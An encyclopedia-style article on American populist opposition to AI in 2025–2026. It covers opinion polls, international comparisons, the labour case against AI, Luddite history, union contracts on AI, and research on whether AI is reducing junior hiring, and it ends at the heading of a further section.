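# Populist opposition to AI and its relation to existential-risk politics

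## What AI populism is and how many people share it

Populist opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that a small, wealthy group is imposing the technology on everyone else and that ordinary people should resist it. It became a force in American politics during 2025 and 2026, as technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres (the warehouses of computers on which AI runs) and some of their executives predicted large job losses. Its supporters include trade unionists, environmentalists, social conservatives and people who do not want a data centre near their homes. Their arguments concern work, wealth and power, personal liberty, and what human life should be like. Another campaign is made up of people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humans without control of their future. The two camps often oppose the same companies, and their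 members disagree about whether to work together.

### Populism and AI populism

Political scientists often start from Cas Mudde's definition of populism. *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004) describes it as a "thin" ideology that splits society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and holds that politics should carry out the people's general will. It is thin because it contains little else. Socialism has a theory of property and nationalism a theory of who belongs, but populism takes its other ideas from whichever fuller ideology its leader already holds. Left-wing and right-wing populists can therefore share an enemy and want opposite things once they have beaten it. American opposition to AI fits this pattern. *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026) names Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Ron DeSantis, the conservative governor of Florida,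 as two leading opponents of data-centre building.

The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, applied the idea to AI. She defines AI populism as a worldview that sees AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" as well as a normal technology. In her account, AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it on an unwilling public to lay people off and surveil them. They do not much care whether ChatGPT helps them or whether driverless taxis are somewhat safer, because usefulness does not make up for a social change they never wanted. On this definition, someone who dislikes AI because it gives wrong answers and would welcome a better version is not an AI populist, but someone who would dislike the better version even more probably is.

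A month later, Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, doubted that most people hostile to AI hold any such theory. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) sets his objection beside Sun's definition. Merchant thinks people see AI as an extension of a system they already found unfair, and one that speeds up the unfairness, so "AI populism" is ordinary populism with a new target. The essay also argues that since about 1980, elites in the English-speaking countries have kept most of the gains from globalisation and automation and passed the costs down, and that people who remember this do not believe the promise that everyone will share in AI's gains.

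The disagreement matters for policy. If people object to AI itself, only restricting or stopping it will satisfy them. If they distrust whoever runs the economy, then windfall taxes on AI profits, shorter working weeks and public stakes in the companies might be enough. The essay proposes all three.

The political scientist Jan-Werner Müller sets a stricter test, which would shrink the category further. For him, a populist must be hostile to elites and also claim that he and his followers alone represent the real people, and that everyone else is a sell-out or an enemy. On the Polish technology site Spider's Web, a commentator applied this test to the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a foundation known for campaigning on existential risk, organised in Washington in September 2026. Sanders attended alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump,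 as well as bishops and trade unionists, and nobody hid their differences. By Müller's standard, that looks more like pluralism than populism. Most American writers on AI, including Sun, use the looser sense.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. With AI, the main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. The campaigners who want to prevent this spent years talking mostly to researchers, company founders and officials. Scientists and company chiefs signed the one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published in May 2023. Lissner describes AI policy as the preserve of specialists "until recently". Sun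 writes that people working on AI safety neglected jobs and mental health for years. She recalls that when she raised the effects on labour with some of them in early 2025, they dismissed the subject as a short-term harm. The street-protest group PauseAI was one exception, and Sun notes that some of the older organisations have since sought allies outside their own circle.

### What Americans told pollsters

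Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. *Artificial Debates*, an essay on the coming populist backlash, reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021, 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and 50% in June 2025, when only 10% were more excited. A paired Pew survey of AI experts and the public, published in April 2025, found that 47% of experts were more excited than concerned, against 11% of the public, and that 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public. These results fit a populist contrast between the people and an elite, although experts also know the tools better than the public does, and many earn their living from them.

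Quinnipiac University asks people by telephone whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 44% of respondents chose harm and 38% chose good. A year later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), harm led by 55% to 34%. It led by 53% to 34% in the autumn poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. On this measure, opinion of AI worsened between the two spring polls and then held steady.

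The figure that writers on AI populism quote most comes from the 2025 poll, in which 60% of people in households with more than $200,000 a year expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 26% in households with less than $50,000. The richest group was still more hopeful in the March 2026 tables, where 52% were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29% of the poorest. But the two groups were about equally worried. 76% of the richest and 79% of the poorest were very or somewhat concerned, which is no real difference given how few wealthy households a poll of this size reaches.

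Polls give more consistent results when they ask about the speed of AI development. In The National Memo's *One More Reason Why Americans Hate Oligarchs' AI*, the economist Paul Krugman cited a *Wall Street Journal* poll from the autumn of 2026 in which 28% wanted AI to move "full speed ahead" and, by his summary, everyone else wanted it slowed or stopped. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought so in a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The AP's story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), adds that 27% found the pace about right and 8% too slow. Registered voters gave similar answers in January, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Across these polls, about a third of Americans accept the present pace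 or want a faster one.

Public opinion of AI in general is less settled. Early in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% a negative one. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become more negative after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Yet Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that opinion of AI was 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. A week later, a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

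Wording explains part of the difference. People asked about "AI" alone may think of the chatbot on their phone, while people asked about "society" think about everyone else. But a separate Fox News poll also asked for a favourable or unfavourable opinion, and found 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable. Opinion also moves quickly. Navigator's net rating among men aged 55 and over rose from minus 10 to plus 12 between September and October. Some of that change is noise from a small subgroup, but the rest fits Merchant's account better than Sun's, since people do not usually drop a worldview within a month.

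The main American polls, with the question in each case shortened:

| Source | Field dates | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 3–7 April 2025 | 1,562 adults | More good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | Good 38%, harm 44% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | Too quickly about 60%, right pace about 30%, too slowly 6% |
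| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Effect on the United States over the next decade? | Positive 17%, negative 42% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | More good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | Good 34%, harm 55% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
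| Navigator Research | 1–5 October 2026 | National | Favourable or unfavourable view of AI? | Favourable 46%, unfavourable 45% |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, from The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Good or bad for society? | Good 42%, bad 57% |

None of these questions measures AI populism as Sun defines it. To do that, a pollster would have to ask the same person both whether an elite is imposing AI and whether people should resist it even where it is useful.

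The closest available evidence on the first is strong. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 47% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll thought the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests, while 5% thought they did. A year earlier the first figure was 37%, and 54% said they did not know enough to judge, so many people were still forming a view about who runs AI. By September 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. However, that poll came from Demand Progress, which campaigns on the issue, and respondents tend to agree with statements that a pollster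 reads to them.

The evidence on the second half is thinner and the numbers are smaller. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI, but only until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% described themselves as angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society. Together, the polls suggest that about half the country or more shares the suspicion behind AI populism, and that between a sixth and a third feels strongly enough to be its core. This is a rough inference because the polls asked different questions, and a single well-designed survey could overturn it.

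Ordinary people also mix the fear of losing jobs to AI with the fear of AI turning against humans, which campaigners keep apart. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the AP that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night without him, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. In *Mapping AI resistance* (The Korea Times, 2026), the Oxford economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey cites Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor. When Ipsos asked whether AI products and services offer more benefits than drawbacks, 85% of respondents in China agreed, as did 80% in India, 77% in Indonesia and about half in Japan. In the United States 38% agreed, and the shares were similarly low in Britain, France and the Netherlands.

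Class alone does not easily explain the backlash. Richer Americans like AI more than poorer Americans do, but the countries that like it best include several middle-income ones. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* attributes the contrast with China to trust, arguing that people there expect to share in future gains because their rulers have raised living standards since 1979. Frey's figures are evidence against explaining the differences between countries by growth alone. Argentina and South Africa are among the most hopeful countries after a generation of stagnation, and Poland and Ireland are less enthusiastic than slow-growing Spain and Italy. Frey argues instead that AI competes with expertise that rich countries already have and supplies expertise that poorer ones lack.

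People can like AI and still want it regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale, and agreement was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

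The two researchers then showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals with randomly varied features, to measure how much each feature raised a proposal's chances of being chosen. Across the seven countries combined, a proposal that put safety first beat one that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance. Respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs leaned towards safety less than others did. This evidence therefore also shows a gap between elites and the rest on AI, but both groups favoured safety.

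### Disliking AI and voting on it

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters, regardless of which side they take. Most of the polls above measure which side people take. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) mentions an NBC News poll in which voters liked AI less than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. That result shows a striking dislike of AI, but not whether anyone would change their vote over it.

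Sun says AI is rising in salience faster than any other issue among American voters, but she gives no figures. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 77% of 1,002 registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The pollsters asked about AI by itself, however, and voters who call AI urgent may say the same of grocery prices and the border. Finding regulation urgent is also different from thinking AI is bad for society. Only 69% of voters under 30 found regulation urgent, against 84% of those aged 65 and over, but in the ABC poll under-30s were the most likely to call AI bad for society.

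Other signs suggest that voters have not yet fitted AI into their politics. In Navigator's October poll 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Sixty-five per cent did not know who Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was, and 83% did not know Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic. A populist movement is still undeveloped when most people do not know its main targets, though Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are famous and unpopular enough to serve as targets instead. In Fox's January poll 53% of voters felt that AI had made little difference to their lives. People are more likely to notice a higher electricity bill, so data centres are a better test than chatbots of whether AI can change votes.

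### Using AI and opposing the industry

Americans' use of AI has risen while their opinion of it has fallen. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults had used a chatbot in the week before its May 2026 survey, up from 52% in early 2025. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of people who research topics with AI rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share who trust its answers most or almost all of the time stayed near a fifth. In an October Navigator poll, 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI said they used it.

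People can do both without being confused, because they can judge what AI does for them separately from what it does to the country. Pollsters who ask the same people both questions get different answers. In the ABC poll, 50% called AI good for them personally and 42% called it good for society. In Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, from November 2025, half of 1,005 registered voters thought it was good for day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society.

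Refusing to use AI also achieves very little. A copywriter who gives up ChatGPT does not stop her employer from replacing her with it, and she may lose ground to colleagues who still use it. The harms that populists fear come from what companies do with the technology at scale, so the obvious remedies are votes, strikes and planning objections, all of which people can pursue while using chatbots. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that Americans disliked AI companies and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers, but many of them still consulted AI about their health or their household budget.

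Using AI can also make people more uneasy about it. About half of the chatbot users in Rainie and Anderson's survey (51%) felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, 39% thought they were growing too dependent, and 22% had felt manipulated. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, monthly use rose six points in the second half of 2025, to 48%, and 63% of voters were extremely or very worried, up seven points from two years earlier. Worry had grown most among voters under 30, who were also three times as likely to use AI monthly as those aged 65 and over.

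### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. In September 2023 Hollywood's writers ended a strike with a contract that limited the use of AI. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill that existential-risk campaigners had backed. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules, and in November electricity costs were a prominent issue in Virginia's election for governor. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to rein in state AI laws. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and someone fired 13 shots at the door of an Indianapolis councilman who had approved a data centre. In September 2026 leaders of AI companies called for slower development, the Pro-Human Assembly met in Washington,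 and Trump told the companies to regulate themselves. Data centres featured prominently in the campaigns for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

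## The labour argument against AI

People who oppose AI on behalf of workers argue that employers are buying it to replace staff, that the staff who remain will have to accept worse terms, and that nobody consulted the workers. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that companies and governments have drawn ordinary people into an AI race without their consent, putting their jobs and data at risk. It criticises economists for treating technology as something that happens to firms and workers, when the owners of capital choose where to deploy it.

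An example with invented numbers shows how AI could weaken a worker's bargaining power. Suppose a paralegal brings in $100,000 a year and her firm could find nobody else to do the work. The firm would pay up to $100,000 to keep her. Then an AI system becomes available that costs $10,000 a year and could do $70,000 worth of her work unaided. Losing her would now cost the firm only $40,000, so that is the most she can hold out for, even if the firm never sacks her or uses the system. But if the same system helps her bring in $200,000, the most she can hold out for rises to $130,000. Competition from other applicants and other employers complicates this, but AI can lower a worker's pay without taking her job. Whether it does depends on how much it adds to her work compared with how much it can do without her.

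The demand for consent is harder to defend. Employers adopted spreadsheets without a vote, and customers who pick a cheaper AI service are also making a choice. Defenders of the labour case answer that the customers who gain and the workers who lose are often different people, and that an employer who changes the whole nature of a job should have to renegotiate it. The Brookings essay calls for measures short of a veto, namely rules on how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, and strong protections for workers in industries that AI disrupts.

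### What the Luddites opposed

The essay takes its title from the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. According to Wooldridge's *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (2026), they smashed more than a thousand machines, and the government deployed as many as 14,000 troops against them.

The historian E. P. Thompson described the Luddites' aims trade by trade in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). The stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire worked on knitting frames, which had been in use for more than two hundred years. They objected to employers who paid below the customary rate, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or made "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide cloth. They broke those employers' frames and often left others alone. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen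 cloth by hand, did want to get rid of the new shearing frames, because the machines did the job they had spent years learning.

Both trades also appealed to Parliament. The croppers asked it to enforce old laws against finishing machinery, but it repealed them in 1809. The stocking-makers' bill to regulate their trade passed the Commons in 1812 but failed in the Lords. Thompson concluded that the revolt came when the state was withdrawing, against the will of the people in these trades, the protection that law and custom had given them. Another historian, Eric Hobsbawm, called machine-breaking of this kind "collective bargaining by riot", since the law banned trade unions.

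Brian Merchant's history of the Luddites, *Blood in the Machine* (2023), has done much to revive their reputation. Brookings takes from it the idea that they were fighting "the enclosure of their future", a comparison with landowners fencing off common land. Merchant and Thompson largely agree about whom the Luddites were fighting. But the popular defence that they had nothing against technology fits Nottinghamshire much better than Yorkshire. Opponents of AI differ in the same way. A warehouse worker who objects to being timed by software might accept better terms, while an illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator may want it gone.

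### Frey's theory of enabling and replacing technologies

Carl Benedikt Frey built *The Technology Trap* (2019) around the difference between enabling and replacing technologies. An enabling technology makes people better at work they already do, or creates new work for them. A replacing technology takes over their tasks and makes their skills worth less. Design software that lets an architect draw faster is enabling, whereas the automatic lift replaced the lift attendant. Frey argued that workers resist replacing technologies for good reason, because the gains may take decades to reach them. In Britain, output per worker rose for much of the early nineteenth century while ordinary wages barely moved, so many Luddites did not live to benefit from the machines.

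In his account, whether resistance succeeds depends on who holds power. Britain's rulers sided with the factory owners and made machine-breaking a capital offence. In China, he writes in a column for The Korea Times, craft guilds kept labour-saving machines out of cotton, silk and other industries until around 1900. He cites the economists Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente, who treat the guilds' power as a key reason why China did not industrialise alongside Europe, though he grants there were many others. The comparison is awkward for both sides of the AI dispute because it shows that organised workers can stop a technology, but that their grandchildren may be poorer as a result.

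The same reasoning lies behind Frey's view that people welcome AI more where expertise is scarce. A patient in Lyon who consults an AI system compares it with a doctor she could have seen instead, while a patient in the Sahel is more likely to compare it with a distant clinic or with nothing. A rice farmer in Bihar who has never met an agronomist can get advice from AI without replacing a human adviser. A University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), found a similar divide to the Ipsos poll, with 74% of Nigerians and 35% of Americans saying that AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

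Frey adds that AI can move jobs abroad as well as eliminate them. If it lets a novice perform more like an expert, a firm can send professional work to a country where novices earn less. The Big Four accountancy firms have cut their British graduate intakes by up to a third since 2023 while hiring more in India, Malaysia and the Philippines. Frey compares this with the effect of satellite navigation on professional drivers, whose pay fell by around 10% once anyone with a licence could work for Uber.

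The theory works less well within a single country. If people dislike AI because it competes with their expertise, then lawyers, accountants and managers should dislike it most, but in the United States well-paid people are more hopeful about it than poorly paid ones. They may expect to be the ones using the tools, or own shares. Their economic position seems to matter more to them than how many of their tasks a machine could do. This is closer to Merchant's view of the backlash, that people are judging whether they will share in the gains.

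### What unions have demanded and won

The best-known contract on AI is the one that ended the strike by the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers. In the spring of 2023 the guild asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text would not count as source material, and that nobody would train AI on its members' work. The studios offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The writers walked out on 2 May and stayed out for 148 days. Their three-year agreement contained these terms:

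- AI cannot write or rewrite scripts, and AI-generated text does not count as source material.
- A writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require it.
- The company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The guild reserves the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids training AI on writers' scripts.

The clause on source material protects writers' pay. A writer who adapts someone else's material can earn less and share the credit. Without the clause, a studio could have generated a rough script with a chatbot and then paid a writer the lower rewrite rate to improve it. The agreement therefore left the technology available but removed much of the saving that made it attractive. It also set minimum sizes for the teams that write television series, which limits the replacement of writers more directly than any of the clauses on AI.

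The guild did not win its demand on AI training. In December 2024 it urged the studios to sue AI companies for using its members' scripts, and in June 2025 Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney for copying their characters. The studios own those copyrights, so writers would not necessarily receive any money if the studios won.

Other unions took the same approach. The actors' union ended its own strike in November 2023 with rules requiring studios to get performers' consent and pay them when making digital replicas of them. Video-game performers struck over similar protections from July 2024 until the following summer. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts kept their ban on fully automated terminals in the contract they ratified in early 2025. Truck drivers, who face more complete replacement, have put much of their effort into state legislation.

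These agreements show that unions can get terms on AI before it has done much damage, but not that the terms save jobs. According to the guild's own figures, television writing jobs fell by about 42% in the season of the strike, mainly because the studios were making fewer programmes, which no clause about chatbots could have stopped. Most workers also have no such contract, since only about 6% of Americans in the private sector belong to a union.

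### Whether AI is already destroying jobs

The most closely watched evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for American firms. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and counted the workers of each age in each group.

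Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. That gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9% in the sample, because the less exposed occupations took on more young people, so the 19% is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. Employment across all ages grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms hired fewer young people but did not sack more, so the people who lost out were applicants who never received an offer.

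Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also studied how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic data that sort conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by whether they automate a task or help a person do it. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use. Use that helped people do their tasks showed no such link, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. This is roughly the pattern Frey's theory would predict, and it is hard to explain by a general slump in office work.

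Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the result weakens when they account for other factors. The shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, is 18 percentage points. It falls to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 after also adjusting for interest rates and remote work, with a margin of error that includes zero. They reply that AI is best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. That is a fair point, but it means their figures cannot separate the effect of AI from that of some other problem affecting graduate jobs.

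The ADP sample may also overstate the national gap. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms. They disagree mostly about education, health and public administration, partly because the Bureau changed how it weights its survey. The timing also raises doubt, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had been slipping back since mid-2020. Of a 30-point relative decline since that peak, 13 points reversed the boom and 17 took young workers below their 2018 and 2019 levels.

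Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they regard neither their 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, nor any other single study as definitive. Their pay data show little sign so far that workers have lost bargaining power. Base salaries for young workers have hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew only slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. But base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, and employers rarely cut it, so a loss of bargaining power could take years to appear there.

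### The remote-work explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are also, for the most part, jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and to remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They think remote work is a better explanation than AI for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder at a distance, so remote firms have a reason to prefer experienced workers.

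Lambert and Schindler compared the effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires, taken from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered the two separately, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either one predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 went on to hire relatively fewer juniors than similar ones that had not.

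In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that AI cannot have started the decline in the junior share of hiring, because the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. He sees remote work and AI as compatible explanations, since remote work broke junior jobs into separate digital tasks that were easier to automate later.

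The Stanford group could not reproduce the result. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work cut the shortfall for young workers only from 18 points to 15, and exposed occupations lagged even among jobs that nobody can do from home. When the group applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the difference comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler inferred seniority from the job title and work history on a CV, while the ADP analysis used age.

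Neither group observed how much AI each firm used. Lambert and Schindler had a record of actual remote job offers but only an estimate of AI exposure, and a crude measure tends to make an effect look smaller than it is. They ran simulations and concluded that their AI measure would have to be implausibly bad to produce their result. Their data also end in 2025. In the ADP records the gap kept widening to June 2026, long after most firms had settled on how many days people spend in the office. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI probably explains a growing part of the change since then.

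Blaming remote work is awkward for labour populists because workers like it. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that the average worker would give up about 8% of pay for the option to work remotely. They consider their finding good news because firms can learn to train juniors who work partly from home.

### Recent graduates and employers' plans

OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a survey by the jobs site ZipRecruiter in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed and 42% were underemployed, meaning they held jobs that do not usually need a degree.

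AI need not be the cause of those figures. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The institute has long ties to trade unions, so it has no obvious motive to play down a threat to workers. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* says that graduates had been losing ground for years before AI spread, and that only 3.7% of American firms reported using it in September 2023. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

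Payroll records omit graduates whom nobody hires. Economists can avoid this problem by studying graduates directly, as Fairlie and Wu did in *The early impacts of AI on employment among recent college graduates* (September 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, calculate a person's exposure to AI from their degree subject, using the jobs that earlier graduates in that subject went into. A history graduate is therefore classified the same way whether she is working in an office, serving coffee or looking for work.

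*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. Asked how AI would affect hiring over the next two years, 31.3% expected to hire fewer entry-level staff, 5.5% expected to hire more, and 63% expected no effect. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected less hiring and 10.1% expected more. These answers did not support the researchers' prediction that AI would raise demand for experienced staff.

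In an experiment within the same survey, researchers asked half the managers to imagine needing extra capacity for routine junior tasks, such as data maintenance, and the other half to imagine needing it for tasks that call for judgement. The second group was less inclined to use AI instead of hiring, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But firms whose revenue was falling, and which expected it to keep falling, were the most likely to say AI would reduce junior hiring (41.9%, against 28.5% of firms in the middle), so some of what managers blame on AI may be ordinary cost-cutting. The survey also recorded only the direction of each firm's hiring plans, not their size, so a few firms that hire heavily could outweigh many that cut back.

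### Why expected losses and power can be enough

Job losses attributable to AI are small so far and fall mostly on people early in their careers. A reasonable person could still accept the labour argument, because timing matters. A union's power comes from what a strike costs the employer, and that cost falls as AI improves. Hollywood's writers struck when no chatbot could write a usable film. Had they waited for a measured fall in employment, the studios would have had more reason to let the strike continue. The same is true of laws, since the croppers found Parliament more willing to drop an old protection than to restore one.

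The losses may also arrive late for reasons unrelated to the technology's limits. Firms that stop hiring juniors save money at once and find out ten years later that they have no experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler cite research showing that starting work in a bad job market can harm people's careers for years. On this view, small numbers are to be expected at the start of a large change.

But forecasts about automation have a poor record. In 2013 Frey himself and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. More than ten years later, American employment had grown. Economists still disagree about how large AI's effects will be. Fortune (2026) describes a running dispute between Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate whose models predict far smaller productivity gains. Small gains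 could still be bad for workers. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but not to make goods much cheaper, so they create little new demand for labour elsewhere.

The argument from power depends less on forecasts. An employer who uses AI to set schedules, grade performance or reject job applications has more control over workers even if the number of jobs never changes. Wooldridge thinks this loss of agency is the largest grievance, larger than the money. He cites a poll in which 40% of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier. That fear can weaken workers, because people who think they are replaceable ask for less. This argument does not depend on the Stanford figures being right, so those figures cannot be cited as proof of it.

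The remedy is a bigger weakness, because union contracts protect people who already have jobs, and the evidence suggests that any harm so far has fallen on people trying to get one. A contract that makes it harder to replace existing staff could lead employers to hire fewer new people instead. A labour movement that took the evidence seriously would bargain over apprenticeships and the number of entry-level places, as the writers did when they won minimum team sizes. The Luddites' complaints about untrained labour show that they also saw the importance of controlling entry to a trade, although they wanted to restrict it.

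### Data that would settle the dispute

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data on jobs would be frequent records of every worker in the country, including age and occupation. These would show whether the 19% gap exists nationally or whether young people have moved to firms outside ADP's sample. To find the cause, researchers would also need to know how firms use AI, which is why Lambert, Schindler and their colleagues, in the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI*, call for detailed workplace data on adoption.

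With both sets of records, researchers could test the two explanations against each other. If AI is responsible, junior hiring should fall most at firms that use it to automate tasks, including firms where everyone comes to the office. If remote work is responsible, junior hiring should recover where firms bring people back, whether or not they use AI. Researchers would still have to account for how firms choose to adopt AI, because a firm's struggles may lead it both to adopt AI and to stop hiring. The closest existing attempt is a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Lambert and Schindler cite. It linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Two years is early, and the average for all workers could hide a loss among the youngest.

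Employment records would not settle whether AI weakens workers' bargaining power. Researchers would need to compare total pay, including bonuses, for workers who do the same job at firms with and without a usable AI substitute, and to find out what happened when those workers asked for a pay rise. If pay fell at the firms with a substitute while headcount held steady, that would be evidence that AI weakens the bargaining power of workers who keep their jobs.

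## The argument that AI serves an elite

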